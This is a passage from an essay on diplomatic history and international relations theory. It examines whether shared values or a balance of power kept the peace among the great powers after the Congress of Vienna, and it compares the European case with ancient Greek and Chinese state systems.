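The crisis ended much as one would expect from a simple balance of power. Two powers asked for too much, three others combined against them, and the two backed down. Kissinger could accept much of this. In his 1956 article he called it dangerous to credit the Congress's success to diplomatic skill or willingness to agree, and pointed instead to the states' domestic structure and relative power. Legitimacy is more useful for explaining what the powers did not do. Prussia threatened war over Saxony, but nobody proposed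 ending its status as a great power, and Castlereagh spent the month after his success finding land for Prussia elsewhere.

Kissinger distinguished between a general equilibrium, which makes it risky for anyone to try to dominate Europe, and a particular equilibrium, which is the historical relations between certain powers, such as Austria's standing in Germany. In this view, the allies quarrelled over the particular equilibrium but all accepted the general one. However, Castlereagh had wanted a strong Prussia from the beginning, to strengthen the centre of Europe against both France and Russia. Because his moderation served British interests so well, it isn't evidence that he was following an agreed rule.

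### A peace France could accept

Kissinger thought the victors in a major war must either crush the enemy so that it cannot fight again or treat it so that it does not want to. A peace that crushes the enemy leaves the two sides with rival ideas of legitimacy and only force to regulate relations between them. Unless the victors dismember the defeated state completely, they will have to hold it down indefinitely. Kissinger thought Europe was in this position between the two world wars.

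The first peace with France, in May 1814, was mild. France kept roughly its borders of 1792 and even the works of art it had plundered. Then Napoleon returned from exile in March 1815, and the allies had to defeat him again, at Waterloo in June. Some 900,000 allied soldiers entered France and lived at the inhabitants' expense. Prussia and the smaller German states now demanded a huge indemnity and wanted to detach provinces from France, including Alsace and Lorraine.

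Castlereagh opposed them, although the Prince Regent, the cabinet and British public opinion all wanted severity. He wrote that the allies should seek "security, and not revenge". He argued that taking away what France had conquered under Louis XIV would commit Britain to defending Europe against an infuriated nation. He also thought that a strong France would be a useful counterweight to Prussia and Russia, and that once one power took provinces, the rest would claim compensation. He eventually convinced his cabinet. Alexander needed less persuading, and Webster credits him with some generosity as well as calculation.

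Under the treaty of 20 November 1815, France lost small pieces of its frontier and paid 700 million francs. It also had to support an occupying army of 150,000 men in its northern departments for up to five years. Private creditors claimed another 1,200 million francs for damage by French armies, but the powers settled these claims for 240 million in 1818. The troops left that year. The four victors admitted France to their consultations at the same meeting that ended the occupation (Lascurettes, 2017, *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*).

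The peace with France is a better case for Kissinger than the Saxon crisis. The victors had an enormous army inside France and could have taken much more. Castlereagh argued, almost entirely on grounds of security, for a settlement that the French would not spend the next generation trying to destroy. He did not have to think that France deserved leniency, so the episode is better evidence for legitimacy as Kissinger defined it than for a moral consensus.

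It is less clear that the terms made France accept the order. Webster points out that the wars had seriously reduced the country's male population, and that Napoleon's conquests had eventually strengthened France's enemies. The French might have lost their desire for conquest even under a harsher treaty.

### Where the agreement stopped

The four victors renewed their alliance on the day of the French treaty. A Russian draft would have pledged them to support the restored Bourbon dynasty and the French constitution. Castlereagh replaced it with his own, which kept "the internal affairs of France in the background". The powers promised to uphold the peace, to exclude Napoleon's family from the throne, and to meet at fixed periods to discuss their common interests.

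Britain also stayed out of the Holy Alliance, in which the rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia promised to conduct their public affairs by Christian principles. Castlereagh dismissed it as a "piece of sublime mysticism and nonsense".

The difference became serious in 1820, after a revolution in Spain. In the *State Paper of 1820*, which the cabinet adopted on 5 May, Castlereagh reminded the allies that they had united to free Europe from French military rule and protect the territorial settlement, not to form "an Union for the Government of the World" or supervise the internal affairs of other states. Britain would act when a real danger threatened the European system, but not on "abstract and speculative Principles of Precaution". Castlereagh also gave a domestic reason. Britain had a popular and national system of government, and had to take its principles of action from that system as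 well as from expediency.

The British government also advised the allies against a meeting of sovereigns over Spain, which might alarm the Spanish, according to an extract in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. Austria, Prussia and Russia did not accept the British view of intervention. Later in 1820 they met at Troppau, in Austrian Silesia, and issued a circular claiming a right to act against revolutions. Castlereagh replied on 19 January 1821 with a despatch to British missions abroad, printed in Hansard as *Circular Despatch to His Majesty's Missions at Foreign Courts*. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the circular had not risked giving a false impression of Britain's position.

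It is hard to say whether the order was still legitimate by Kissinger's definition. He had included agreement on the permissible methods of foreign policy, and the powers now disagreed about whether a government could send an army to suppress a revolution in another country. But he had also said it was enough that no major power was so dissatisfied that it adopted a revolutionary policy, and Britain was far from doing so. This looser test makes the claim that legitimacy preserved the peace less informative, because almost any period without a general war would pass it.

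Lascurettes finds that the treaties of 1814–18 gave the great powers a special status, required them to agree on territorial changes, and provided for regular meetings. He adds a less explicit principle, that the powers would look favourably only on conservative governments. Britain accepted the terms on status and territory, and Castlereagh enthusiastically supported the meetings, but Britain refused to turn the preference for conservative governments into a duty to defend them by force.

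Kissinger concluded that both ministers failed despite their successes. Castlereagh could not make Britain a permanent part of the Concert, and Metternich could not preserve the principle he had worked to establish. Kissinger thought Castlereagh failed partly because he went beyond what the British people, given their experience, could support.

### Legitimacy and moral consensus

Kissinger thought that a nation judges foreign policy by its own idea of justice, because it has no other standard. A stable order therefore has to reconcile what he called "different versions of legitimacy". British ministers who answered to Parliament could accept the same borders as a tsar who believed himself an instrument of God, without either side adopting the other's reasons. Morgenthau expected more agreement than this, since the princes he described shared a code of honour.

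The two writers are otherwise close. Both thought restraint works best when nobody discusses it. Kissinger wrote that people in a stable order do not reject the alternatives, because they cannot conceive of them. Morgenthau gave the same explanation for why French governments never considered destroying Germany's population. Both were also wary of sincere belief. Kissinger thought the fundamental problem of politics was "not the control of wickedness but the limitation of righteousness". If a society's idea of justice leaves no room for any other, he expected its relations with other societies to be based on force. Powers with different beliefs can therefore share a framework, but only if each one's beliefs allow the others to exist.

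Powers that share a framework must still agree on which demands are excessive, even if they disagree about why. Morgenthau's test, which puts the same concrete case to each rival, works for legitimacy too. Austria and Prussia would have failed it over Saxony in December 1814. Two months later they had negotiated an answer both could accept, although their beliefs were no closer.

Legitimacy also requires less than a moral consensus, which can forbid an act even if every power would benefit from it. A legitimate order forbids only what the powers have agreed to forbid, and Kissinger's definition counts only the major powers. They could divide a weaker neighbour among themselves and the order would still be legitimate, as long as none of them felt cheated.

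### The later books

Kissinger described the Vienna settlement more favorably in *Diplomacy* (1994) than he had in 1957, and came much closer to Morgenthau's moral consensus. In 1957 he told readers not to confuse legitimacy with justice, and thought any settlement would seem somewhat unjust to each of its members. In *Diplomacy*, as quoted by a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, he attributed the long peace to a stable territorial balance and "a sense of shared values". He wrote that the equilibrium was moral as well as physical, and that power and justice were "in substantial harmony".

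The claim about shared values is also easier to attack than the argument of 1957. The reviewer objects that Metternich had very few values in common with George Canning, who succeeded Castlereagh, or with Palmerston, and thinks that exhaustion and low levels of armament probably did more to prevent war. The first objection is weaker against the 1957 argument, since Metternich and Canning could have accepted the same framework without sharing values, but the objection about exhaustion and armament is just as strong.

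Kissinger still thought that moral agreement could not replace a balance of power. He admired Woodrow Wilson's understanding of what motivates Americans, but rejected Wilson's belief that moral guarantees would keep the peace better than geopolitical ones. He also compared Franklin Roosevelt's plan for four great powers to police the postwar world with the Holy Alliance, which he described as a coalition of victors upholding shared values. The reviewer notes that the Allies' unity had disappeared by the Potsdam Conference of 1945.

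*World Order* (2014) returned to the more modest idea of a common framework. Kissinger now started from the Peace of Westphalia, which he valued for its rules and limits, above all each state's sovereignty in its own territory. According to the United States Studies Centre, he thought that "limited wars over calculable issues" had replaced wars between universal creeds, and that the European system had worked by keeping moral absolutes out of politics. The French revolutionaries threatened this system because they recognised no prescribed limits on what a state could do. The centre's reviewer reads the book as a plea for tolerance between political systems and an argument against the belief that American power could spread democracy everywhere.

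By then Kissinger was applying the idea to the whole world. He had already written in *Diplomacy* that no one had ever needed to assemble an order from so many different perceptions. The five courts of 1815 differed over constitutions and revolutions, but all were Christian monarchies, and their ministers had been negotiating with one another for years. Their experience is therefore weak evidence that rules alone would be enough for powers with less in common.

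## What kept the peace among the powers after 1815?

Morgenthau gave conflicting accounts of moral consensus in nineteenth-century Europe, which should be the best case for it. Early in *Politics Among Nations*, he dated the second period of consensus from 1815. Two hundred pages later, discussing the Concert of Europe as a form of international government, he wrote that it had lacked a strong moral consensus but had still preserved the general peace for ninety years, roughly from the 1820s to 1914.

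Morgenthau gave three causes for the peace among the powers after 1815. A weak form of the older European moral consensus survived, helped by the humanitarian feeling of the age. The powers could expand overseas instead of taking territory from one another. The period also had a series of gifted diplomats who knew how to make peace and keep wars short. He thought the diplomats mattered most.

One can reconcile the two passages. A faint consensus is still a consensus, and in the earlier passage he may have meant only that the powers took the survival of the state system for granted. But the concession damages his theory, because it means that a balance with only a weak common morality went ninety years without a general war. If ministers can keep the peace mostly through their own skill, rivals who share very little might also keep it, provided they happen to have skilled ministers.

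### Principle and interest in the 1820s

Morgenthau also thought that the powers had put their interests ahead of principle in the first real tests after Vienna: the revolutions of 1820, the Greek revolt of 1821, and the dispute over Spain in 1822.

The eastern monarchs claimed a general right to suppress revolutions, but each government applied the principle where it suited its own position. When revolutions broke out in Spain and Naples in 1820, Tsar Alexander was ready to send an army to Spain. Metternich did not want Russian troops marching across Europe and preferred to leave Spain alone, but he wanted Austrian troops to crush the revolution in Naples because Austria dominated Italy. Britain, despite its State Paper, did not object to Austria protecting itself in Naples. Two years later, at the Congress of Verona, the eastern powers backed a French invasion of Spain. Britain refused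 to take part because it did not want French influence to spread to Spain and its American colonies.

The Greek revolt was a harder test, because Russia's principles and interests conflicted. When the Greeks rose against the Ottoman sultan in spring 1821, he was, under the monarchs' own doctrine, a lawful ruler facing rebels. But Russia had been expanding at Ottoman expense for more than a century and claimed to protect Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire. In April the Ottoman authorities hanged the Greek patriarch in Constantinople, and by the end of the summer Russia had broken off relations.

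Alexander did not go to war, although his minister Ioannis Kapodistrias, a Greek, favoured a firm line against the Turks. Alexander reportedly answered that a war would only help the revolutionary committee he believed was directing events from Paris. Castlereagh and Metternich encouraged this fear, since neither wanted Russia closer to the Mediterranean.

Alexander died in December 1825. His brother Nicholas I began his reign by putting down a revolt of army officers, so he had more reason than most rulers to dislike rebels. Yet within four months he had agreed with Britain to press the sultan to grant the Greeks self-government. France joined them in 1827, and that October the three fleets destroyed the Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino. Russia declared war on the sultan in 1828. The principle supported Metternich's position throughout, but he could not use it to stop the other powers.

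The later part of this story supports Morgenthau's conclusion about interest, but the years from 1821 to 1825 fit it less well. Russia had a motive, a pretext and a large army, yet it did not go to war, partly because its ruler thought a war would endanger monarchy everywhere.

The end of the war is easier to explain. In 1829 a Russian army reached Adrianople, with little left between it and Constantinople. Nicholas asked a committee of senior officials whether Russia should let the Ottoman Empire collapse. They advised him to preserve it, because a weak neighbour was better than the strong ones that might replace it. The officials considered letting the empire collapse and decided that it would not benefit Russia, so they were not following a moral rule in Morgenthau's sense.

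In *The Myth of the European Concert* (1997), the political scientist Korina Kagan used the Ottoman crises of 1821–41 to test whether the Concert restrained the powers, and concluded that it hardly did. In her view, the powers cooperated when their interests coincided and otherwise competed, so there is little unusual restraint to explain. Schroeder counts some of the same events as successes, because diplomacy prevented a Russo-Turkish war for seven years, the war ended on moderate terms when it did come, and Greece became independent.

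Schroeder counts crises that ended without a war between great powers, while Kagan looks for a power that gave up something it wanted because of the Concert. Kagan's is the better test of a shared standard, and only Alexander's patience comes close to passing it. But she applies it to a hard case. The Ottoman Empire was not a party to the Vienna settlement, so a poor record there is weaker evidence of how the powers behaved on the Rhine or in Italy.

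### Culture, fear and rules

People who credit shared values with the long peace may mean the common culture of Europe's rulers, their shared fear of revolution, or the rules they had agreed on about territory and consultation. These strengthened and weakened at different times, so one can compare each with the record of war, as the table does very roughly.

| Period | Common culture among rulers | Common fear of revolution | Agreed rules | Wars between European great powers |
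|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1713–1792 | Strong | Weak | Few | Frequent |
| 1815–1848 | Strong | Strong | Strong | None |
| 1849–1871 | Weakening | Uneven | Weakening | Four, from the Crimean War to the Franco-Prussian War |
| 1871–1914 | Weaker | Uneven | Occasional conferences | None until 1914 |

Shared culture cannot by itself explain why the nineteenth century was more peaceful than the eighteenth, because it was present in both. The aristocrats who spoke French at one another's courts were at least as close in 1740, when Frederick II of Prussia seized Silesia from Austria, as they were in 1820.

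The culture around the balance of power may have changed after 1815. *The Legacy of the Wars for the International System* presents the post-Napoleonic balance as both an arrangement of forces and a cultural and moral narrative. According to *Taming the Evil Passions*, the phrase "balance of power" became a "projection screen" after 1814–15 for people's desires for peace and security. The phrase was part of an idiom that diplomats and artists spread across Europe and that also appeared in Sir Walter Scott's novels. This differs from the eighteenth century. But people can attach very different hopes to the same words, as they did with Wilson's Fourteen Points, and enthusiasm for a phrase does not show that any government gave something up for it.

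Fear of revolution fits the dates much better, since it was strongest in the decades when the great powers did not fight. One of Schroeder's two objections to this explanation is that earlier wars had also left people exhausted and afraid of upheaval. The Thirty Years' War was probably worse than the Napoleonic Wars, allowing for differences in population and economic development. After every great war from 1648 onward, some statesmen desperately wanted a lasting peace, including Robert Walpole in Britain and Cardinal Fleury in France in the early eighteenth century, but they achieved far less than the statesmen of 1815–48. This is also a problem for Morgenthau's explanation, because it suggests that able and well-meaning diplomats were not enough.

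Schroeder's other objection is that peace among the great powers survived the revolutions of 1848–50. These revolutions were more widespread than those of 1789–93 and almost as radical. They discredited Metternich's system and made Austria and Prussia open rivals again. Conservatives began to rely on strong armies and active foreign policies to win popular support, instead of on solidarity among monarchs. Wars broke out in northern Italy and Schleswig-Holstein, and one great power fought in each. If conservative solidarity had been keeping the peace, the peace should have collapsed. But by the end of the revolutions, no two great powers had fought each other, and no international boundary or treaty had changed.

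This is a strong argument, but Russia's intervention in Hungary weakens it. In 1849 the Hungarians were close to breaking away from the Austrian Empire, and the young emperor Franz Joseph asked Tsar Nicholas for help. Nicholas sent a large army, which defeated the Hungarians and withdrew without taking any territory. A tsar who thought only of his relative power could have let his neighbour break up, or demanded a province in return for his help. Nicholas had a selfish motive too, because Polish officers were serving with the Hungarians and he feared a rising in Poland. Still, fear of revolution plainly influenced him during the upheaval that is supposed to have ended it, and it may have helped produce the peaceful outcome that Schroeder attributes to the system. That fear did not bind Austria to Russia for long. In 1854, during the Crimean War, Austria threatened to fight Russia unless Nicholas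 withdrew from the Danubian Principalities.

Fear of revolution probably doesn't count as a shared morality. Some rulers did believe that thrones were sacred, but the fear mostly reflected a common interest in stopping revolutionaries. The rulers showed restraint toward one another partly so that they could crush revolts in Hungary and Naples.

The remaining explanation is the rules. Skidelsky's *What the Concert of Europe Can Teach Us About Preserving Peace* (2023) argues that the Concert had a normative purpose, although people often describe it as a mechanism for maintaining the balance. He emphasises a rule against changing borders without the other powers' consent. The written basis for cooperation was slight. Encyclopedia.com's *Concert of Europe* describes Article 6 of the alliance of November 1815, which provided for future meetings, as little more than a "pious exhortation" by the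 standards of earlier European relations. It also describes a consensus on the status quo of 1815 among powers that were equal in that each could disrupt an agreement. Governments can respect a rule like the one on borders without sharing a morality, because they only have to recognise who could wreck the arrangement.

The powers followed the rule on consent in the most important cases. They jointly negotiated the independence of Greece and Belgium. But in 1846 Austria annexed Cracow, a free city created by the Congress of Vienna, after getting approval only from Russia and Prussia. Britain and France only protested. Palmerston warned that if the treaty did not hold on the Vistula, it might not hold on the Rhine or the Po either. Three powers had broken the rule when the victim was a small Polish republic and no other great power had much to lose. Their support for the rule therefore looks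 more like part of a bargain among strong states than a conviction about borders.

Of the three, the rules best match the period 1815–48, and Schroeder thinks they outlived the fear of revolution. But why governments obeyed the rules still needs explaining, and several scholars think they can explain it without shared values.

### Balancing and the memory of war

Kenneth Waltz offered the most general answer in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them, and at a minimum they want to survive. A state that ignores a growing rival risks conquest, so states learn to build up their strength or find allies, and they copy the methods of those who succeed. Balances of power therefore keep forming, whatever rulers believe and whether or not anyone wants them.

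Waltz's theory fits the coalitions that formed against Napoleon and, during the quarrel over Saxony, against Russia and Prussia. But it has trouble explaining why the great powers partitioned and fought in the eighteenth century and negotiated in the nineteenth. Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia were the great powers in both 1770 and 1820, and there was no government above them at either date. If the structure was the same, it cannot explain the change in their behaviour. Waltz could fairly reply that he set out to explain why balances recur, not how long a peace will last, but that leaves the long peace unexplained.

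Robert Jervis accepted that states usually behave much as Waltz describes and asked when they stop. In *From Balance to Concert* (1985) he argued that an ordinary balance of power requires that any state be able to ally with any other and that governments regard war as a normal tool of policy. A long war against a state that tried to dominate everyone can suspend both conditions. The victors distrust the defeated power too much to want it as an ally, and everyone remembers how destructive the fighting was.

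Jervis described the effect in terms of payoffs. With made-up numbers, suppose two governments each gain 3 if both cooperate, but either could gain 5 by cheating while the other cooperates, so each is tempted to cheat. After a great war, both know that a quarrel could bring the fighting back and let the defeated enemy recover. If this lowers the value of cheating from 5 to 2, each does best by cooperating as long as it expects the other to do the same, even though neither government has become any kinder.

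This explains why cooperation was closest in the first years after 1815 and loosened as a new generation took over. The part about alliances is less convincing, since Austria and Britain were ready to ally with France in that quarrel over Saxony. And the coalition war against Louis XIV produced no comparable concert after 1713, despite all the efforts Schroeder lists.

Jervis identified two later concerts, in 1919–20 and 1945–46. Both followed wars even more destructive than Napoleon's, yet neither lasted more than about a year, while the concert of 1815 lasted, in a weakened form, until the Crimean War. So the shock of war may start a concert but not be enough to sustain it. Shared values might help sustain one, and the quick break between the Western powers and the Soviet Union after 1945 fits that idea. The peace of 1919 fits it less well, because Britain and France were both parliamentary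 democracies but soon disagreed over how to treat Germany. Little can be concluded from only three cases that differ in so many other ways.

### Borders that enforced themselves

*Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev 2005) offers the most precise alternative explanation. It argues that the Vienna settlement lasted because its borders gave the right powers a reason to defend it, which does not require any state to have changed its goals.

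He calls the arrangement a self-enforcing equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no actor can do better by changing its behaviour, given what it expects the others to do. The equilibrium is self-enforcing if the actors punish violations out of self-interest, without a court or police. This works only if someone has an interest in resisting any serious change to the borders, and those who resist are strong enough to hurt the state that tries it.

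Suppose again that A, B and C have 40, 30 and 30 divisions. A wants a border province from B that is too small to affect the overall balance. B will resist but cannot win alone, and C has no reason to help. Now suppose a peace conference gives C the land next to that province. C's aims are as selfish as before, but it will now help B defend the province, because losing it to A would leave C's new territory exposed. A therefore faces 60 divisions instead of 30.

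Deterrence of this kind is aimed at powers that would like to change the settlement. Strong powers also have to be fairly satisfied with it, meaning each must get about as much from peace as it could expect from a war. Suppose A and B are dividing territory worth 100, A could expect to win 60 of it by fighting, and a war would cost each side 10. War would leave A with 50 and B with 30, so both do better under any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70. A settlement that gives A only 35 will not last, whatever A promises when it signs. Slantchev argues that the bargaining at Vienna produced a stable result because what each power obtained roughly matched its military strength.

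Before the French Revolution, the southern Netherlands, roughly today's Belgium, belonged to Austria, which was so far away that Emperor Joseph II tried to exchange them for Bavaria. After 1815 they belonged to an enlarged Dutch kingdom, and Prussia had large new territories nearby on the Rhine, so a French advance to the north would threaten a great power at once. Slantchev thinks the victors could redraw the map so freely because Napoleon had already eliminated most of the small states of central Europe.

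Successful deterrence is hard to observe because the forbidden act never happens. Slantchev therefore looks for occasions when governments tested one another's resolve or signalled their own. Both should happen from time to time, since no government can be certain how the others will react. The Belgian revolution of 1830 led to such a test. In February 1831 a Belgian congress chose a son of the French king Louis-Philippe for its throne, but the king declined the offer under British pressure. That August, French troops entered Belgium to drive out a Dutch army and were slow to leave. They withdrew after Palmerston made it clear that staying would mean war. A French government with a moral objection to gaining control of Belgium would not have needed the warning. The powers then accepted an independent and neutral Belgium, which changed the map of 1815 without giving France the advantage that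 the others feared.

Slantchev's account is weaker on the role of beliefs. He deliberately leaves out most of the social and cultural background and assumes from the start that the character of the states had probably not changed. If he is right, peace could have lasted without new values, but they might still have made the agreement easier to reach or keep.

The evidence from the wars is also mixed. The first one between great powers began over the Ottoman Empire, which the settlement of 1815 did not cover. Slantchev could cite this as support, but so could Morgenthau, because the sultan's lands also lay outside the common culture of the Christian monarchies. Italy is harder for Slantchev to explain. Its borders were almost the same in 1858 as in 1830, yet in 1859 no power came to Austria's aid when France and Sardinia-Piedmont fought it for Lombardy. The difference was Russia, which now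 resented Austria's conduct in the Crimean War and the peace terms of 1856. One can describe this equally well as a power no longer gaining enough from the settlement to defend it, or as the end of the solidarity that had brought a Russian army to Austria's rescue in 1849.

### British and Russian predominance

Waltz, Jervis and Slantchev all assume that several powers were able to check one another. Schroeder, in *Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?* (1992), called this description misleading. Britain and Russia were stronger than Austria, France and Prussia and much harder to attack. When the two worked together, as they did in the major crises between 1815 and 1848, they decided the outcome, and the other three could not have balanced against them. Britain was the leading power in western Europe and Russia in the east. Schroeder thought the others tolerated this because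 the two usually left their power unused and allowed lesser powers smaller spheres of influence.

On this view, peace should have depended much more on relations between Britain and Russia than on agreement about values. The record fits this view well. By the 1830s Britain was supporting constitutional governments in Spain and Portugal, while Russia had renewed its understanding with Austria and Prussia against revolution. Britain had less in common politically with Russia than with France. Yet in 1840 Britain joined Russia, Austria and Prussia to force Muhammad Ali, the ruler of Egypt, out of Syria, although France supported him. France threatened war and then backed down. The long peace among the great powers ended in 1854, when Britain and Russia went to war.

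Schroeder attributes the two powers' moderation, which their predominance does not explain, to new rules and practices. He argues that statesmen worked these out during the long struggle with Napoleon, after the old habits of shifting alliances and grabbing compensation had repeatedly failed them. In his 1986 article he insisted that the system constrained statesmen whose aims were often no more peaceful than their grandfathers'. The rules also did not stop strong powers from using cooperation for their own ends. Schroeder cites research on how Russia exploited its partnership with Britain during the Greek crisis of 1826–29.

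Gruner (1992) replied that the settlement was still a balance of power, though a reformed one. He describes a carefully balanced system of states of different sizes and strengths, with built-in checks, and thinks the forces behind it were more complex than Schroeder allows. The German Confederation may have been one such check. It joined Austria, Prussia and more than thirty smaller states in a league that could defend central Europe but was too loose to attack anyone. If Gruner is right, the other three powers depended less on British and Russian self-control than Schroeder thinks. The disagreement is partly about words. Schroeder contrasts "equilibrium" with "balance of power", but the historian Kronenbitter objects that this distinction seems arbitrary because people at the time hardly used the terms that way.

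Schroeder's best evidence for the rules comes from two men who wanted to break them. By 1859 Camillo Cavour, the prime minister of Sardinia-Piedmont, had a secret agreement with Napoleon III for a war against Austria, which had almost no friends. European diplomacy still blocked him, and in April he was ready to resign in despair. Austria then rescued his plan by sending an ultimatum that made it look like the aggressor. Otto von Bismarck, who took charge of the Prussian government in 1862, needed four years to manoeuvre Austria into a war under the right conditions, and he got his war with France in 1870 only through great luck and French blunders. Schroeder points out that eighteenth-century rulers had found wars easy to start and hard to end, while Cavour and Bismarck had the opposite experience.

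Neither man shared the conservative morality of 1815, so their consciences cannot have delayed them. They had to worry about how other governments would react, and those governments evidently still thought that a state needed a respectable reason for war. This limited shared standard could make aggression awkward for a determined statesman but could not prevent it.

This restraint also did little for smaller states. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, King Wilhelm wanted to take Austrian territory, but Bismarck, who expected to need Austria's friendship later, talked him out of it. Austria gave up Venetia to Italy but lost no land to Prussia. Prussia did annex Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and Frankfurt, which had been on the losing side or in Prussia's way.

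## Do other state systems bear the claim out?

Europe's rulers after 1815 had a lot in common, and it is hard to tell how much of it they needed to keep the peace. Other state systems are a better test, because some had a common culture but little restraint, while others had the reverse.

Morgenthau claims that a moral consensus is necessary for a balance of power to moderate its members, so a single clear case of rival powers staying moderate without one would refute him. Neither he nor Kissinger claimed that a consensus is sufficient to make powers treat each other moderately, since both thought the powers also had to be able to check one another by force. But anyone who hopes to make rivals safer simply by giving them common values is assuming that a consensus is sufficient, or nearly so.

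### Systems and societies of states

The English School, a group of mostly British scholars who study the rules and customs that states follow, generalized the claim. Martin Wight, one of its founders, compared several historical cases in his posthumous *Systems of States* (1977). He thought a system of states would not come into being without "a degree of cultural unity among its members". E-International Relations notes that, by his account, the Greek, ancient Chinese and modern European systems all emerged in regions with a keen awareness of a shared civilization.

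In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull distinguished a system of states from a society of states. States form a system when they have enough contact that each must take the others into account. They form a society when they also recognise some common interests and values, regard themselves as bound by common rules, and run common institutions such as diplomacy. Two kingdoms whose armies meet at a river for the first time belong to a system. Once each sends envoys to the other and expects them not to be killed, the kingdoms begin to form a society.

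Bull thought that any society of states has to limit violence, keep promises and make possession reasonably secure. States can want these things for selfish reasons, so his definition allows a society whose members have very different moralities. But he accepted that the main historical societies of states had all grown from a common culture.

In *Culture and international society*, Buzan (2010) finds two hypotheses in Wight's work, that states need a shared culture to form a society and that a society of states will become unstable if it expands beyond its original culture. Neither is quite Morgenthau's claim about restraint, because a society of states can form, and even last, while its members treat one another brutally.

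Wight was also vague about what he meant by culture. Buzan cites an objection by the international relations scholar Alan James that Wight's "common culture" could be a deep historical inheritance or just a set of agreed rules. If agreed rules are enough, the first hypothesis is almost true by definition, since a society of states is a group of states with agreed rules. Wight saw that a common culture could range from a little shared identity among elites to something that included whole populations, but he did not say how much was required.

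### Rules without a common culture

Some groups of states had rules but no deep common culture. In the fourteenth and thirteenth centuries BC, the kings of Egypt, Babylonia, Assyria and the Hittites, who ruled much of what is now Turkey, called one another "brother" and arranged royal marriages. They wrote to one another in Akkadian, a Mesopotamian language that was foreign to the Egyptians and the Hittites. The Egyptians and Hittites fought a great battle at Kadesh, in Syria, in about 1274 BC. Some fifteen years later they made a treaty of peace and mutual defence and called on the gods of both countries to witness it. No surviving record mentions a later war between them. Assyria's growing power gave the Hittites, at least, a good reason to want peace.

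Wight knew of this case. He called such arrangements secondary systems and, in Buzan's summary, listed their features as a common diplomatic language, dynastic alliances, commercial treaties and "some sense of order". Buzan criticises him for leaving secondary systems out of his argument about culture.

The Indian Ocean, a later example, is better evidence of common rules than of military restraint. Hindu, Muslim, Chinese and other merchants traded there under shared customs long before Europeans arrived. The legal historian C. H. Alexandrowicz studied the treaties that Europeans made with Asian rulers from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, and concluded that the two sides had often dealt as equals. Buzan writes that Indian Ocean practice was the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius's leading precedent when he argued for freedom of the high seas. But the Portuguese made merchants there buy passes,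 and seized ships that did not carry them.

In *Culture and Order in World Politics* (2020), Andrew Phillips and Christian Reus-Smit argue that international orders normally arise among people of different cultures. They say an order depends on an accepted way of organising these differences, which they call a diversity regime. Even Europe fits this, since the Peace of Westphalia gave Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists a recognised place in the Holy Roman Empire. An observer in 1618 would hardly have predicted a stable society of states from Europe's cultural unity. Historians who start from an order that lasted can almost always find something its members had in common.

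The present worldwide society of states is the largest test of Wight's second hypothesis. Decolonisation after 1945 roughly tripled its membership and brought in all the world's major cultures, and the English School expected this to weaken the society. Buzan thinks the pessimists were largely wrong, because governments nearly everywhere now accept sovereignty, non-intervention and diplomacy. He adds that these rules suit most governments because they protect whoever is already in power. Democracy and human rights are more contested, in his view, because they can threaten a government's control at home.

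European powers spread many of the rules by force, so the wide acceptance of those rules is not evidence that other states agreed with them at first. It does suggest that states can adopt a framework under pressure or for convenience and later come to believe in it. Kissinger described a similar sequence after 1815, when the powers came to take for granted a balance that had first served their security.

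Together, these cases are strong evidence against Wight's view that a society of states needs cultural unity to begin. They are weaker evidence against Morgenthau, because most of them show little about how moderately the strongest powers behaved.

### Greek cities

The Greek cities shared a common culture, but it was not enough to restrain them. In Herodotus's account, the Athenians promised Sparta in 479 BC that they would never make terms with Persia, because all Greeks shared the same blood, language, shrines and customs. In 431 BC the two cities began a war that lasted twenty-seven years, with an interval of uneasy peace. To get Persian money for its fleet, Sparta recognised the Persian king's claim to the Greek cities of Asia Minor, and it went on to win the war.

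In the Peloponnesian War, both sides massacred Greeks who had surrendered to them. In the *Republic*, written a few decades later, Plato proposed that Greeks stop enslaving other Greeks and burning their houses. The proposal shows that some Greeks thought their common identity ought to limit war, and that it was not limiting war very much.

The clearest case of restraint toward a member of the Greek state system came at the end of the Peloponnesian War. When Athens surrendered in 404 BC, Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy it. According to Xenophon, the Spartans refused to enslave a city that had done so much for Greece against Persia. Instead, they made the Athenians pull down their long walls, give up all but twelve of their warships, and follow Sparta in war and peace. A shared past may have saved Athens, but Sparta may also have wanted to keep it as a counterweight to Thebes, much as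 Castlereagh later wanted a strong France.

Persia also complicates the idea that the Greek balance rested on Greek culture, because it was in practice a member of the balance without sharing that culture. It paid for one side's navy, and in 386 BC the Greek cities accepted a general peace on terms the Persian king dictated.

### China's Warring States

The Chinese states before 221 BC also had much in common. They had all grown out of the realm of the Zhou kings, and their nobles performed similar rites and used closely related forms of writing. Early on, some rulers observed strict limits in war. In 638 BC the Duke of Song refused to attack an army from the state of Chu while it was crossing a river, and again while it was forming its lines. He lost the battle and later died of a wound. His people blamed him for the defeat, so support for the code was evidently already weakening.

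By the fourth century BC, seven large kingdoms dominated the region and were raising huge armies of peasants. The historian Sima Qian wrote that the kingdom of Qin killed about 400,000 prisoners after defeating Zhao at Changping in 260 BC, though modern historians doubt the number. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered its six rivals.

Victoria Tin-bor Hui, in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), asks why similar competition produced an empire in China and a lasting balance in Europe. According to Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's account of her work in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), the strongest state can exploit the problems of a defensive coalition. It can offer one member a reward for staying out and bribe officials in another. It can also reform its own government to raise more men and money.

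In the example of A, B and C, A can try to keep C from rescuing B by promising C part of B's territory, or by paying C's chief minister to recommend peace. Qi, a kingdom on the eastern coast, stood aside while Qin destroyed the five kingdoms between them, then surrendered with hardly any resistance. Sima Qian says that Qi's chief minister had taken Qin's money.

A common culture did not prevent this, and one part of it, the hope for a single ruler, may even have helped Qin. The philosopher Mencius said that the world would be settled by being united, and many other thinkers of the period shared that hope. According to Morgenthau, European princes agreed instead that the balance itself should survive their quarrels. If he is right, restraint depends on whether the powers believe that their rivals should continue to exist, and people can share a language, rites and a moral vocabulary without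 believing that.

### Renaissance Italy

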